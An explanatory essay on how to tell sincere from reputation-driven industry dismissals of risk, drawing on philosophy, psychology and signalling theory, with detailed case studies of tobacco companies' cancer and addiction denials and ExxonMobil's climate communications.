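# Sincere and reputation-driven dismissals of technological risk: which signals tell them apart

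## Sincerity, accuracy and what counts as a signal

A dismissal of technological risk is a public statement, by the people who build a technology, that an alleged harm is unreal, negligible or too uncertain to act on. Cigarette makers made such statements about lung cancer, oil companies about climate change and phone makers about brain tumours. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now dismiss the fear that their systems could escape human control. The builders usually know the technology better than outsiders do, but they also stand to lose a great deal if the public becomes afraid of it. Most listeners cannot check the science, so they judge the speaker.

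Whether a speaker believes a statement and whether the statement is true are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished them in *Truth and Truthfulness*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he named two virtues of a truthful person: accuracy, which is care in weighing the evidence before forming a belief, and sincerity, which is telling others what one believes. The reviewer adds an example of a speaker who has both virtues and is still wrong. A lookout with every reason to think a bear is coming shouts that one is, but the figure approaching is an enemy fighter in a bear suit.

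A dismissal is sincere if the speaker believes it, even if the belief is convenient. It has held up if the best later evidence finds the alleged harm absent or far smaller than critics claimed. Someone deciding whether to smoke, or whether to regulate smoking, cares mainly about whether the dismissal holds up.

### Believed or not, true or not

A dismissal is reputation-driven when people make it for its effect on standing, sales, lawsuits or regulation, and would probably have made it whatever they believed. Seth Baum, a risk researcher, drew a related distinction in 2018 while studying doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Yampolskiy (2021) restates it in *AI Risk Skepticism*: intellectual skepticism aims at better understanding, while politicized skepticism has some other motive. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A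 Political Tool* (2018), Baum's own summary of the work, traces the political kind to the tobacco industry's effort to sow doubt about cancer. It also describes a kind with less money behind it, in which researchers profess doubt to protect their field's reputation and funding.

Baum conceded that the line is not always clear, because one statement can have both motives. Mixed motives are probably normal. An executive can believe that a product is safe and also say so to support the share price. It is then more useful to ask whether the executive would have made the same statement after privately changing their mind than to ask which motive is the real one. If they would have, the statement is not evidence of what they think, even if they believe it, and it belongs with the reputation-driven dismissals.

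Dismissals of risk can be sincere or reputation-driven, and either kind can be right or wrong. The tobacco companies' denial that cigarettes cause cancer was reputation-driven and false. Bankers who dealt in mortgage securities before the 2008 crash were wrong to dismiss talk of a housing collapse, but they seem to have been sincere, since they were buying houses themselves. The molecular biologists who raised an alarm in the 1970s over recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) later withdrew most of their warnings, sincerely as far as anyone can tell, and their revised view has held up. The least familiar case is a reputation-driven dismissal that is correct. The mobile-phone industry worked hard to manage its image while denying that handsets cause cancer, and the evidence so far supports the denial.

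### How a convenient belief becomes a sincere one

Psychologists have found good reason not to treat a convenient conclusion as a sign of bad faith. Motivated reasoning is the unconscious habit of believing information that suits a preferred conclusion and discounting information that does not. People who reason this way still think of themselves as objective. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* cites a classic study from the 1950s in which students from two Ivy League universities judged an official's disputed calls in a football game. Each group favoured its own team and maintained that it was being impartial.

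Philosophers disagree about nearly everything to do with self-deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) offers a minimal description in which a motive or emotion leads someone to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Nobody has to plan this. On the account that the philosopher Alfred Mele defends, people test their beliefs with an eye to which mistake would hurt them more. For example, an engineer at a chemical firm would lose a career's work by wrongly deciding that the product is dangerous, but would suffer little for now by wrongly deciding that it is safe. So, without ever lying, the engineer demands overwhelming proof of harm and accepts thin proof of safety.

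At four international debating competitions, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021, *Self-Persuasion*) measured how little it takes to start this process. The organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to argue for or against topical motions, so nobody had picked a side out of conviction. After the debaters had prepared for fifteen minutes, but before anyone spoke, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual claims that would help or hurt their side were true, and how likely their side was to win the parallel debates in other rooms. Accurate answers raised the chance of a cash prize.

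The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had been randomly assigned, and they rated that side's case more highly. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated the effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation on two of their three measures. They found only weak evidence of a shift on the third, which was how debaters divided money between charities. A tenfold larger prize made no statistically significant difference, and an hour of listening to the other side barely changed the gap between the two sides. More experienced debaters had less biased factual beliefs but were just as overconfident about their assigned position.

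The effect is modest, roughly a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, and students at a weekend tournament differ from chief executives. But the debaters had only fifteen minutes and no salary at stake, while people who build a technology have years, a salary and colleagues who mostly agree with them. Builders also choose their work, and people who think a technology is harmless are presumably more likely to build it. It would be surprising if the effect were weaker among builders, though a debating tournament can't settle that. Yampolskiy, who argues that AI researchers have a plain conflict of interest, quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something if his pay depends on not understanding it. Taken literally, the remark describes someone who has failed to understand and is therefore sincere, though people tend to apply it to liars.

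A sincere belief is weaker evidence when the person holding it has an interest in the matter. In *Experts*, a study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, the philosopher Goldman (2001) observes that interests can leave opinions "less likely to be accurate even if sincere". The supporting figures come from a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This is an instance of the funding effect, the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the industry. The whole gap could have arisen without anyone lying, and some of it may have innocent causes, such as companies backing the more promising drugs.

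Sincerity is also harder to judge when an organisation makes the statement, because the people behind it may disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the biologist Robert Trivers's explanation of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his account, NASA had strong incentives to rate the danger from the O-ring seals in the booster rockets as small. Its safety unit mishandled data that suggested otherwise, and the people who knew better worked in parts of the organisation that the decision-makers did not hear from. If Trivers is right, the managers who called the seals safe believed it, while others at NASA did not. A statement's sincerity depends on what the people who made or approved it believed, and a dissenting engineer's report is evidence about their belief only if it reached them.

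### What a listener can go on

A signal is an observable feature that is more common with one kind of dismissal than with the other. A speaker's manner is a poor signal. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel have proposed that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods show none of the cues of a conscious liar. Critics answer that people are bad at spotting liars anyway, so self-deception would be unnecessary. On either view, listeners can't reliably judge sincerity from a steady gaze. Goldman is similarly wary of quick, smooth answers in a debate, since coaching can produce them. A financial interest is a reason to discount what builders say, but it doesn't help much to tell the two kinds of dismissal apart, because nearly all builders have one, including the honest ones.

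Words alone are a weak signal when the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use that phrase for statements that do not directly affect anyone's payoff. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer does not. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If the job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she claims high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing. In between, Sally may want to exaggerate a little but not to land in a job she cannot do. Vague claims can then still carry some information, but they have to get vaguer as her wish to exaggerate grows.

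A builder who calls a product safe is often in the same position as the Sally who wants the job regardless, because the company would like the public to believe the statement whether or not it is true. But a firm that expects the courts to ruin it within three years of a fatal defect has good reason to find out whether its product is dangerous and say so. Long-run harms are the hard case because the speaker may have retired before the consequences arrive. Farrell and Rabin also note that real people lie less than the theory predicts, so even a builder's unsupported statement is some evidence.

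Conduct can be much better evidence of sincerity than words. A costly signal is conduct that would burden someone who did not believe the statement it supports more than someone who did. A national advertising campaign does not qualify, because it costs a lying company no more than an honest one. Chemists who feed the product to their own children are giving a costly signal, because if they thought it poisonous they would expect to harm them.

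Strategists have studied the same idea for governments. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, describes pledges and actions that leaders cannot back out of without political, reputational or financial loss. In the full study, CSET distinguishes four mechanisms: tying one's hands with a public commitment, sinking costs at the outset, committing to costs that come in later instalments, and taking on an upfront cost that can be offset over time. A manufacturer that promises to withdraw a product if it proves harmful is trying to tie its own hands, but the promise works only if outsiders can tell when the product has proved harmful.

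Most of the surviving evidence about past dismissals falls into four families. *Private behaviour* is what builders do with their own money and health when they have no audience. Of the four, it is the most likely to put something of their own at stake. It is evidence of what they believe, but it is very little evidence of whether they are right. A banker who buys a house at the top of the market, for example, shows confidence in prices that are about to fall.

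*Hedging* is wording that limits a speaker's commitment, such as "I believe" or "no proven link". Lawyers hedge to keep a company out of court, but careful scientists hedge too, so the same phrase can appear in a sincere dismissal or a reputation-driven one. Stronger evidence that a dismissal is reputation-driven is that people express greater doubts in private than they admit in public.

*Internal documents* allow that comparison. They are also scarce. The European Environment Agency notes that American lawsuits released millions of tobacco-industry papers and that outsiders have no such view into most corporate sectors. (The open files therefore come disproportionately from industries that somebody sued, which skews any tally made from them.)

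Goldman thinks *track record* may be a layperson's best evidence. He argues that people who don't understand a field can still grade an expert's past answers once enough time has passed to make them easy to check. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Old dismissals of risk can be checked in the same way, and the results bear directly on accuracy. But when a harm takes thirty years to appear, the builder may have no record yet, or only a record on some other product.

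### A worked example with invented numbers

How far a signal should move a listener depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a listener is 50% sure a dismissal is reputation-driven, then finds a memo in which someone at the company contradicts the public line. Such memos turn up in 80% of reputation-driven cases and 20% of sincere ones, where perhaps a worried deputy wrote down a view that the company's leaders did not share. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Out of 200 dismissals, 100 of each kind, 80 reputation-driven ones and 20 sincere ones would come with a memo, so a listener who finds one should be 80% sure that the dismissal is reputation-driven.

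Suppose also that reputation-driven dismissals prove wrong 70% of the time and sincere ones 40%. Before the memo, the chance that this dismissal was wrong stood at

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55.

With the memo in hand it is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64.

The memo might ruin the company's reputation for honesty, but it raises the chance of error by only nine percentage points. That rise equals the change in the chance of bad faith (0.30) multiplied by the gap between the two error rates (also 0.30). Even a signed confession of bad faith could not raise the chance of error above 70%, and if both kinds of speaker were wrong equally often, the memo would not change it at all. The memo has a likelihood ratio of 4 for bad faith but only about 1.5 for error.

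All this assumes that the memo is evidence of whether the dismissal is mistaken only because it is evidence of whether the dismissal is sincere. If the listener already knew which kind of dismissal it was, they would learn nothing more about the product from the memo. This is a reasonable assumption for a memo about messaging, in which an executive worries about lawsuits or tells colleagues to keep quiet. It is also reasonable when a manager has merely picked up the worries of outside critics. Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts explains why. A second opinion adds weight only if its holder is more likely to share the first opinion when it is true than when it is false. Followers who would agree in either case add no weight, however many there are.

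The assumption fails for a memo that reports the company's own animal tests, because those results depend on what the product does to animals, whatever the company later tells the public. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that such results are three times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not, whether the dismissal is sincere or reputation-driven. The odds of error then rise from 64:36 to 192:36, and the chance of error rises from 64% to about 84%. The tests add 20 percentage points, compared with nine from the evidence of bad faith, and would add as much if the company had published them itself.

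## Tobacco: denial against the companies' own research

The cigarette makers' long denial that smoking causes cancer is the clearest known case of a dismissal that was both insincere and wrong. It took shape in December 1953, when the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The press had reported new studies, including experiments on mice, that linked smoking with cancer. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, organised the meeting, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, which dates it to 14 December, while PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to 15 December. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, to help them respond.

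The tobacco companies also agreed not to compete on safety. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), an appeals court ruling in the government's later lawsuit against the industry, quotes the firm's planning memo. No company was to suggest that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, or that a filter or a special tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". Without the pact, a manufacturer that thought its brand was safer could have profited by saying so, and smokers would have learned something. The pact doesn't prove that the executives believed the cancer research, since people who thought the scare was baseless might also want to stop rivals from exploiting it.

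### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, fourteen companies and trade associations ran *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million people. The sponsors called the mouse experiments inconclusive and cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" as saying there was "no proof" that smoking causes lung cancer. They promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". They gave their own opinion in one sentence: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

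Nearly every claim in the advertisement is hedged. It attributes the scientific points to authorities, says only what the companies "believe", and does not name any finding that would count as proof. Some of this wording was defensible in 1954, when a sincere doubter could have signed the Frank Statement. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial ruling in the same lawsuit, found that scientists did not reach a consensus on smoking and disease until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But an honest hedge ought to weaken as the evidence grows, and the industry kept calling the matter an "open question" for more than forty years.

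Two months after the advertisement, George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in a speech that the company would stop business the next day if it had any knowledge that its product harmed consumers. Only Philip Morris could say when it had such knowledge, so the commitment was less costly than it sounds.

### What company scientists and lawyers wrote

Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published cancer research in February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting. He concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and companies and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

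In 1962, Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, went further, calling the evidence against cigarette smoke overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant. He also noted that the research department had left much of its own data unpublished, partly because the data concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer. In 1961, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, had told the press that recent research findings "weaken rather than support" the case against smoking. The government quotes that press release in *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, part of its submissions to Kessler's court.

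The frankest early admission about addiction came from Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, who wrote in July 1963 that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. According to the same government filing, he wrote in 1966 to the firm's British affiliate to promote a joint effort by the companies to resist regulation, attack the studies linking smoking to disease and suppress unfavourable information. In February 1969 William Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris, advised his research director to be careful about presenting cigarette smoke as a drug. Dunn said that it was of course a drug, but that the idea would have dangerous implications with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it spread outside the company.

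The best-known paper of all, an unsigned Brown & Williamson document of 1969, concedes less than people often suppose. In the passage that Trinity College's *Fake News* quotes, the writer calls doubt "our product" and the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The writer does not admit there that cigarettes cause cancer. But someone who thinks of doubt as a product will go on supplying it whatever the evidence shows, which is what makes a dismissal reputation-driven. (Oil companies later took a similar approach to climate science.)

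Teague's survey is good evidence of what a Reynolds chemist believed, but it adds almost nothing to the case against cigarettes because it summarised outside research that anyone could read. Rodgman's report is also evidence about cigarettes themselves, because his department had studied the smoke and found carcinogens in it. For a listener in 1962 who had seen both papers, either was reason enough to lose confidence in the company's honesty, but Rodgman's was the main reason to worry more about smoking.

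These papers are a tiny selection from the industry library at the University of California, San Francisco, which holds about 150 million pages according to *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper introducing an AI tool for searching such collections. A handful of damning memos cannot show how common such views were inside the companies. *INDRA* also warns that employees wrote some internal papers with a future lawsuit in mind, a habit it calls "eavescasting". That would tend to make the files look more innocent than the companies were, and it can hardly explain why a general counsel wrote that nicotine is addictive.

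### "I believe" under oath

On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a congressional subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Six used Wyden's word and said they believed it was not, though people usually remember all seven saying so. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds replied instead that cigarettes and nicotine do not meet the classic definition of addiction, because they do not intoxicate.

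None of them faced a perjury charge. The federal perjury statute covers a witness under oath who wilfully states any material matter "which he does not believe to be true". Someone who says "I believe nicotine is not addictive" while privately thinking the opposite has made a false statement about a belief, and that can be perjury. An editor's note in SourceWatch's *Portal Talk:Tobacco* (2009) gives the popular but mistaken explanation that they were not charged because they had said "I believe" and American law does not punish beliefs.

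Leaving out the word "believe" would not have made prosecution much easier, because the government would still have had to prove that a witness who said nicotine is not addictive knew the claim was false. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* shows that William Campbell of Philip Morris left the word out of his opening statement, telling the subcommittee that "cigarette smoking is not addictive". He was never charged over that statement either.

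The executives had a better defence in the meaning of "addictive". Johnston told the subcommittee that smoking could be habit-forming, like coffee and television, but was clearly not in the same class as heroin. Edward Horrigan of Liggett also made the comparison with heroin and cocaine. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris papers, reports that the company argued to a drug advisory committee that same year that scientists had no agreed definition of addiction, so whether a substance was addictive was largely a matter of opinion. The company preferred older criteria that required an addictive drug to intoxicate. Internal slides from 1995 show that some of its scientists doubted that nicotine was the only thing driving people to smoke. Their doubt was much narrower than the one their chief executive had expressed, but a defence lawyer could have used it.

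By September 1996, the Justice Department had widened a perjury inquiry into several tobacco executives to examine whether the industry had systematically misled Congress and government agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. About a dozen tobacco employees had received subpoenas to testify before a grand jury. The department also considered a criminal racketeering indictment but abandoned the idea, according to FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*. In 1999 it closed the criminal inquiry without charging any of the seven, and that September it sued the companies in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower.

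No court decided whether the seven executives had lied. Even the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998), which compared their testimony with the internal documents, called the testimony "at best, disingenuous and, at worst, lying". The documents are strong evidence that people in the companies had thought nicotine was addictive for thirty years, but weaker evidence of what each executive believed. Horrigan, for example, told the subcommittee that he had joined the industry only sixteen years earlier, and Liggett more recently than that.

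### Executives who smoked

Campbell also cited his own behaviour. He told the subcommittee that smokers did not appreciate being called drug addicts, and that he was one of the country's 50 million smokers. An anecdote points the other way. Dave Goerlitz, a model in advertisements for Winston cigarettes, recalled asking R.J. Reynolds executives whether any of them smoked, and one answered that they only sold the stuff. This is one man's recollection, and he had since turned against the industry. There seems to be no systematic count of how many tobacco executives smoked.

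Counting the executives who smoked would not help much. Smoking is weak evidence that someone sincerely doubts the danger, even though smokers bear the risk themselves, because millions of people who accept that cigarettes kill still smoke. In a 1993 federal survey, about 70% of adult smokers said they wanted to quit completely. Many executives had presumably started young, before they had any view on the evidence, and a cigarette company is an awkward place to quit. Campbell also made his remark publicly, in a room full of cameras.

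Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of executives who sincerely doubt the harm smoke, compared with 40% of those who privately accept it. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a listener who started at even odds would be only 56% sure that a smoking executive was sincere. Smoking is even weaker evidence that an executive sincerely doubts nicotine is addictive, because an addicted person would be expected to keep smoking. Executives who encouraged their own children to smoke would have given much better evidence that they doubted the harm. Quitting on a doctor's advice while still denying the danger in public would have been good evidence that an executive privately accepted it.

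### Who wrote the reassuring reviews

By the 1980s the argument had spread to passive smoking. Internal papers in the government's lawsuit showed that the companies worried about the lack of "objective science" on their side and feared what their own research might find. According to the D.C. Circuit, they set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would appear independent.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (JAMA, 1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined whether reassuring conclusions were associated with tobacco industry ties. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, had assessors rate their quality, and checked whether the authors had industry ties. In 39 of the reviews (37%), the authors concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of those 39 (74%) had authors with industry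 ties.

| Authors | Reviews | Found no harm |
|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without industry ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

After allowing for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted a "not harmful" conclusion. The odds of such a conclusion were about 88 times as high when an author had industry ties (odds ratio 88.4), although the conclusion was only about seven times as common, appearing in 94% of affiliated reviews and 13% of the others. The odds ratio is imprecise because only two affiliated reviews found harm, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, which runs from 16 to 477, is a very large effect.

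Knowing who had paid the author told a reader far more about the likely conclusion than knowing whether the review had passed peer review. It told the reader much less about sincerity. The industry could have chosen scientists who already doubted the harm, and those scientists could have meant every word. The companies that chose them are harder to excuse. (Researchers have found a funding effect in mobile-phone studies too.)

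### What Judge Kessler found

The civil trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers. She found that before 1964 they had recognised internally the growing evidence that smoking causes disease, and that they had begun their joint campaign to deny the link in the 1950s. In the ruling's introduction, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), she wrote that they had known many of the facts about addiction and disease "for at least 50 years or more". She also found that lawyers played a central role, steering scientists towards some research and away from other research, and vetting scientific papers and public relations material.

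According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the evidence, the companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be any healthier, because smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. For some time the companies seem to have understood this better than public health researchers and regulators did, and they went on selling the brands as a reassurance to worried smokers. But Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

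The appeals court largely upheld her ruling in 2009. R.J. Reynolds (2010) then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, objecting that nobody had alleged or found that any individual at the companies "said anything they believed to be false". This objection is serious because a company can hold a damaging memo in one department while an executive in another sincerely denies its contents. But the appeals court had already held that the evidence supported an inference that executives who made or approved the denials knew they were false. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

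## Oil and climate: accurate private forecasts, doubtful public advertising

By the late 1970s, scientists at Exxon were studying how carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and their conclusions largely matched those of outside researchers. From 1989, Mobil and later the merged ExxonMobil paid for newspaper pieces that mostly treated the subject as unsettled. That dismissal proved wrong, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, now calls human influence on the climate an established fact. The evidence from the tobacco files is mostly hand-picked memos, but in the oil case researchers have tried to measure the gap between what a company's people wrote to each other and what it told the public.

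### Counting the documents

In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon papers on climate change. ExxonMobil replied that its critics had cherry-picked them, pointed to a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, and invited people to read everything and decide for themselves. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) gathered 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 "advertorials" from The New York Times, which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. Most of the peer-reviewed publications came from ExxonMobil's own list, so its critics had not selected them. The internal papers are a less reliable sample because most became public through reporters, though ExxonMobil had offered 22 of the 32 in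 its own defence.

The two researchers marked passages in each document that accepted or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. They then graded the whole document as acknowledging this, doubting it, doing both or taking no position. Because doubt is a normal part of science, they excused doubts that were reasonable at the time. Up to 1990 they excused doubt that the planet was warming, and up to 1995 doubt that humans were responsible, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years. One researcher coded every document. To check the coding, both independently coded a random 36 documents, and they agreed on 93% of the passage codes and 89% of the overall grades.

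Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. A change of mind at the company probably doesn't explain the difference. The internal documents date from 1977 to 1995 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, but Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they compared only documents from overlapping years. It would also be strange for a company to grow more doubtful as the evidence accumulated.

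One example of what the coders counted is a 2000 advertisement headed "Unsettled Science", in which ExxonMobil said that scientists could not possibly attribute the recent warming to human causes. Supran (2024) notes in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, that the IPCC had reported a "discernible human influence" five years earlier. ExxonMobil also wrongly claimed that this finding had not been peer-reviewed, even though the company's chief climate scientist had contributed to the report.

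ExxonMobil is largely right that it did not hide its climate research, since its scientists published much of it. However, its newspaper advertisements gave readers a different account from the one in the journals. That is enough to show that the public was misled, but the people who approved the advertisements were insincere only if they knew and accepted the scientists' findings.

*Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Respondents* (Brulle, Franta and colleagues, 2026), submitted to the Supreme Court by a group of scholars that includes Supran and Oreskes, traces how climate science reached Exxon's management. James Black, a senior scientist, briefed management in 1977 and 1978. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran one of Exxon's research laboratories, wrote that "a clear scientific consensus" had emerged, and two months later managers received a primer on the greenhouse effect. Yet in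 1996 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chairman and chief executive, called the evidence that human activity affects the climate "inconclusive". These records prove that scientists had told Exxon's managers, but they do not quite prove that Raymond believed them.

Some of the well-known strategy papers are ambiguous. In August 1988 Joseph Carlson, an Exxon spokesperson, advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Much was uncertain in 1988, and someone who sincerely thought the press was ignoring this might have given the same advice. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for how the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, edited its own primer on the science. According to Brulle and colleagues, an internal draft said that the basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "is well established and cannot be denied", and that the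 rival theories were unconvincing. The coalition cut both passages before publication and told the public that any human contribution to warming was probably very small.

ExxonMobil's later statements are more hedged. In 2017 Rex Tillerson, its former chief executive, wrote to a senator that he understood greenhouse gases to be "a factor" in rising temperatures but not "the 'key' factor". His successor, Darren Woods, told Congress in 2021 that the gases "can contribute" to the effects of climate change. Supran objects that "can" implies doubt and "contribute" implies other large causes. Lawyers worried about lawsuits might have chosen the same words, so the hedges are weak evidence of what either man thought. By 2021, though, the IPCC attributed almost all of the warming to greenhouse gases, which made it much harder to hedge honestly.

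### ExxonMobil's objections

In 2020, ExxonMobil published a formal critique of the 2017 study in the same journal. Its best argument rested on the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999. The internal papers came mostly from Exxon, while Mobil had placed the earlier advertorials. If one company says privately that the planet is warming and a competitor publicly doubts it, neither has contradicted itself.

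Supran and Oreskes answered with a reply and an addendum. The journal lists the addendum as a correction, but it extends the study rather than retracting its conclusion. They added documents they had not known about in 2017 and reported that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, that Exxon had also promoted doubt in public, and that the merged company had continued to do so. Brulle and colleagues also report that a Mobil climate expert had privately found the theory that the sun was driving recent warming unpersuasive. In 1997, however, Mobil told readers of The New York Times that factors other than human emissions might matter more. The 2017 percentages therefore don't reliably show how far Exxon alone contradicted itself, but the merger does not fully account for the gap between private research and public statements.

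A second complaint came from Kimberly Neuendorf, a content-analysis specialist hired by ExxonMobil, who argued that the study fell short of her field's standards for reliability and objectivity. The study's authors graded the documents themselves and could see whether each one was a memo or an advertisement. High agreement between two people who share an outlook doesn't rule out a shared bias. But a serious bias should produce misgraded documents, and according to Supran, the company did not dispute any of the grades in its formal critique. It would take a lot of misgrading to change the result, because the gap was 80% to 12%.

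### Scoring the forecasts

In 2023 Supran and Oreskes, with the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, checked how accurate the company's private forecasts had been. They collected every available projection of global warming that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, including some the scientists took from outside models. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade.

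A temperature forecast depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. The researchers therefore judged accuracy in two ways. One test compared predicted and observed rates of warming, so a bad guess about emissions counted against the forecaster. The other adjusted for the difference between the heating effect the forecaster assumed and the one that occurred, which is a fairer test of the climate science. A projection passed if it matched the observations within the statistical margin of error, and 63% to 83% passed, depending on the measure. Supran told the Senate committee that the projections were at least as skilful as those from independent academic and government models.

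Exxon's scientists had a good forecast of warming in 1982, but nobody could yet know how good it was. Their best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1 °C, a wide range. In the same 1982 document they wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and that a trend would probably not be detectable before 1995. An executive who read this closely could honestly have called the matter uncertain in 1982. Repeating that claim in 2000 was much harder to defend, because the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate in 1995, and this was the detection that the company's scientists had told management to wait for.

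In 1982, Exxon's forecasts would have given an outsider only modest extra evidence about the climate, because they agreed with published research. They still added some evidence, since Exxon ran its own climate models and had no commercial reason to want this answer. By 2015 the forecasts also had a track record, and three decades of observations had given Exxon good reason to trust its own modellers. Yet that year Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3 °C.

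### Platforms and pipelines for higher seas

Some oil companies also planned for a warmer world when they designed their own projects. Brulle and colleagues give two examples from a 2015 Los Angeles Times investigation. In 1994 Exxon and its partners in Europipe, a gas pipeline from the North Sea to the German coast, allowed for higher seas and more frequent storms in its design. In 1996 Mobil and Imperial Oil, a Canadian company in the Exxon group, assumed a sea-level rise of half a metre when they designed the Sable offshore gas project in Nova Scotia.

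The evidence on thawing ground concerns planning, not finished structures. Another Los Angeles Times report says that Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Imperial, told an engineering conference in 1991 that long-lived Arctic projects would have to assess how potential warming would affect sea ice and permafrost. He said this openly to fellow engineers, so it was not a secret.

Such designs don't prove that the companies privately believed what they publicly denied, though critics often present them as proof. Insurance against an unlikely event can still be good value. Suppose raising a platform costs $5 million, and leaving it low would mean $100 million of damage if the sea rose as forecast. Raising it pays if the chance of that rise is more than 5%, so an engineer who thought the forecasts were probably wrong, but gave them one chance in five of being right, would still raise it. Regulators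 may also have expected such designs, since the Europipe partners described their assumptions in documents they submitted to European authorities. The engineers who drew up the plans were also presumably not the people who wrote the advertisements.

So the designs look mostly like routine engineering caution, and they are weak evidence that any executive thought serious warming was likely. They are better evidence against the claim that the science was too uncertain to act on, because the companies did act on it when doing so was cheap and protected their own property. A company could still reply that half a metre of clearance costs far less than giving up fossil fuels. A costlier decision, such as abandoning a profitable coastal refinery because of the forecasts, would have revealed much more about what executives believed.

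ExxonMobil's internal carbon price is also uncertain evidence that the company accepted climate science. The company assumed that governments would one day charge for emissions and included that cost when it assessed large investments. Someone who thought climate science was nonsense would still do this if they expected politicians to believe it.

### New York's securities case

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015 under the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud law. By the time the case went to trial in 2019, the main issue was whether the company had misled shareholders about the carbon price it used in planning. The state argued that ExxonMobil had told investors it was applying one set of carbon costs while its planners used lower ones, and that this made its projects look safer than they were.

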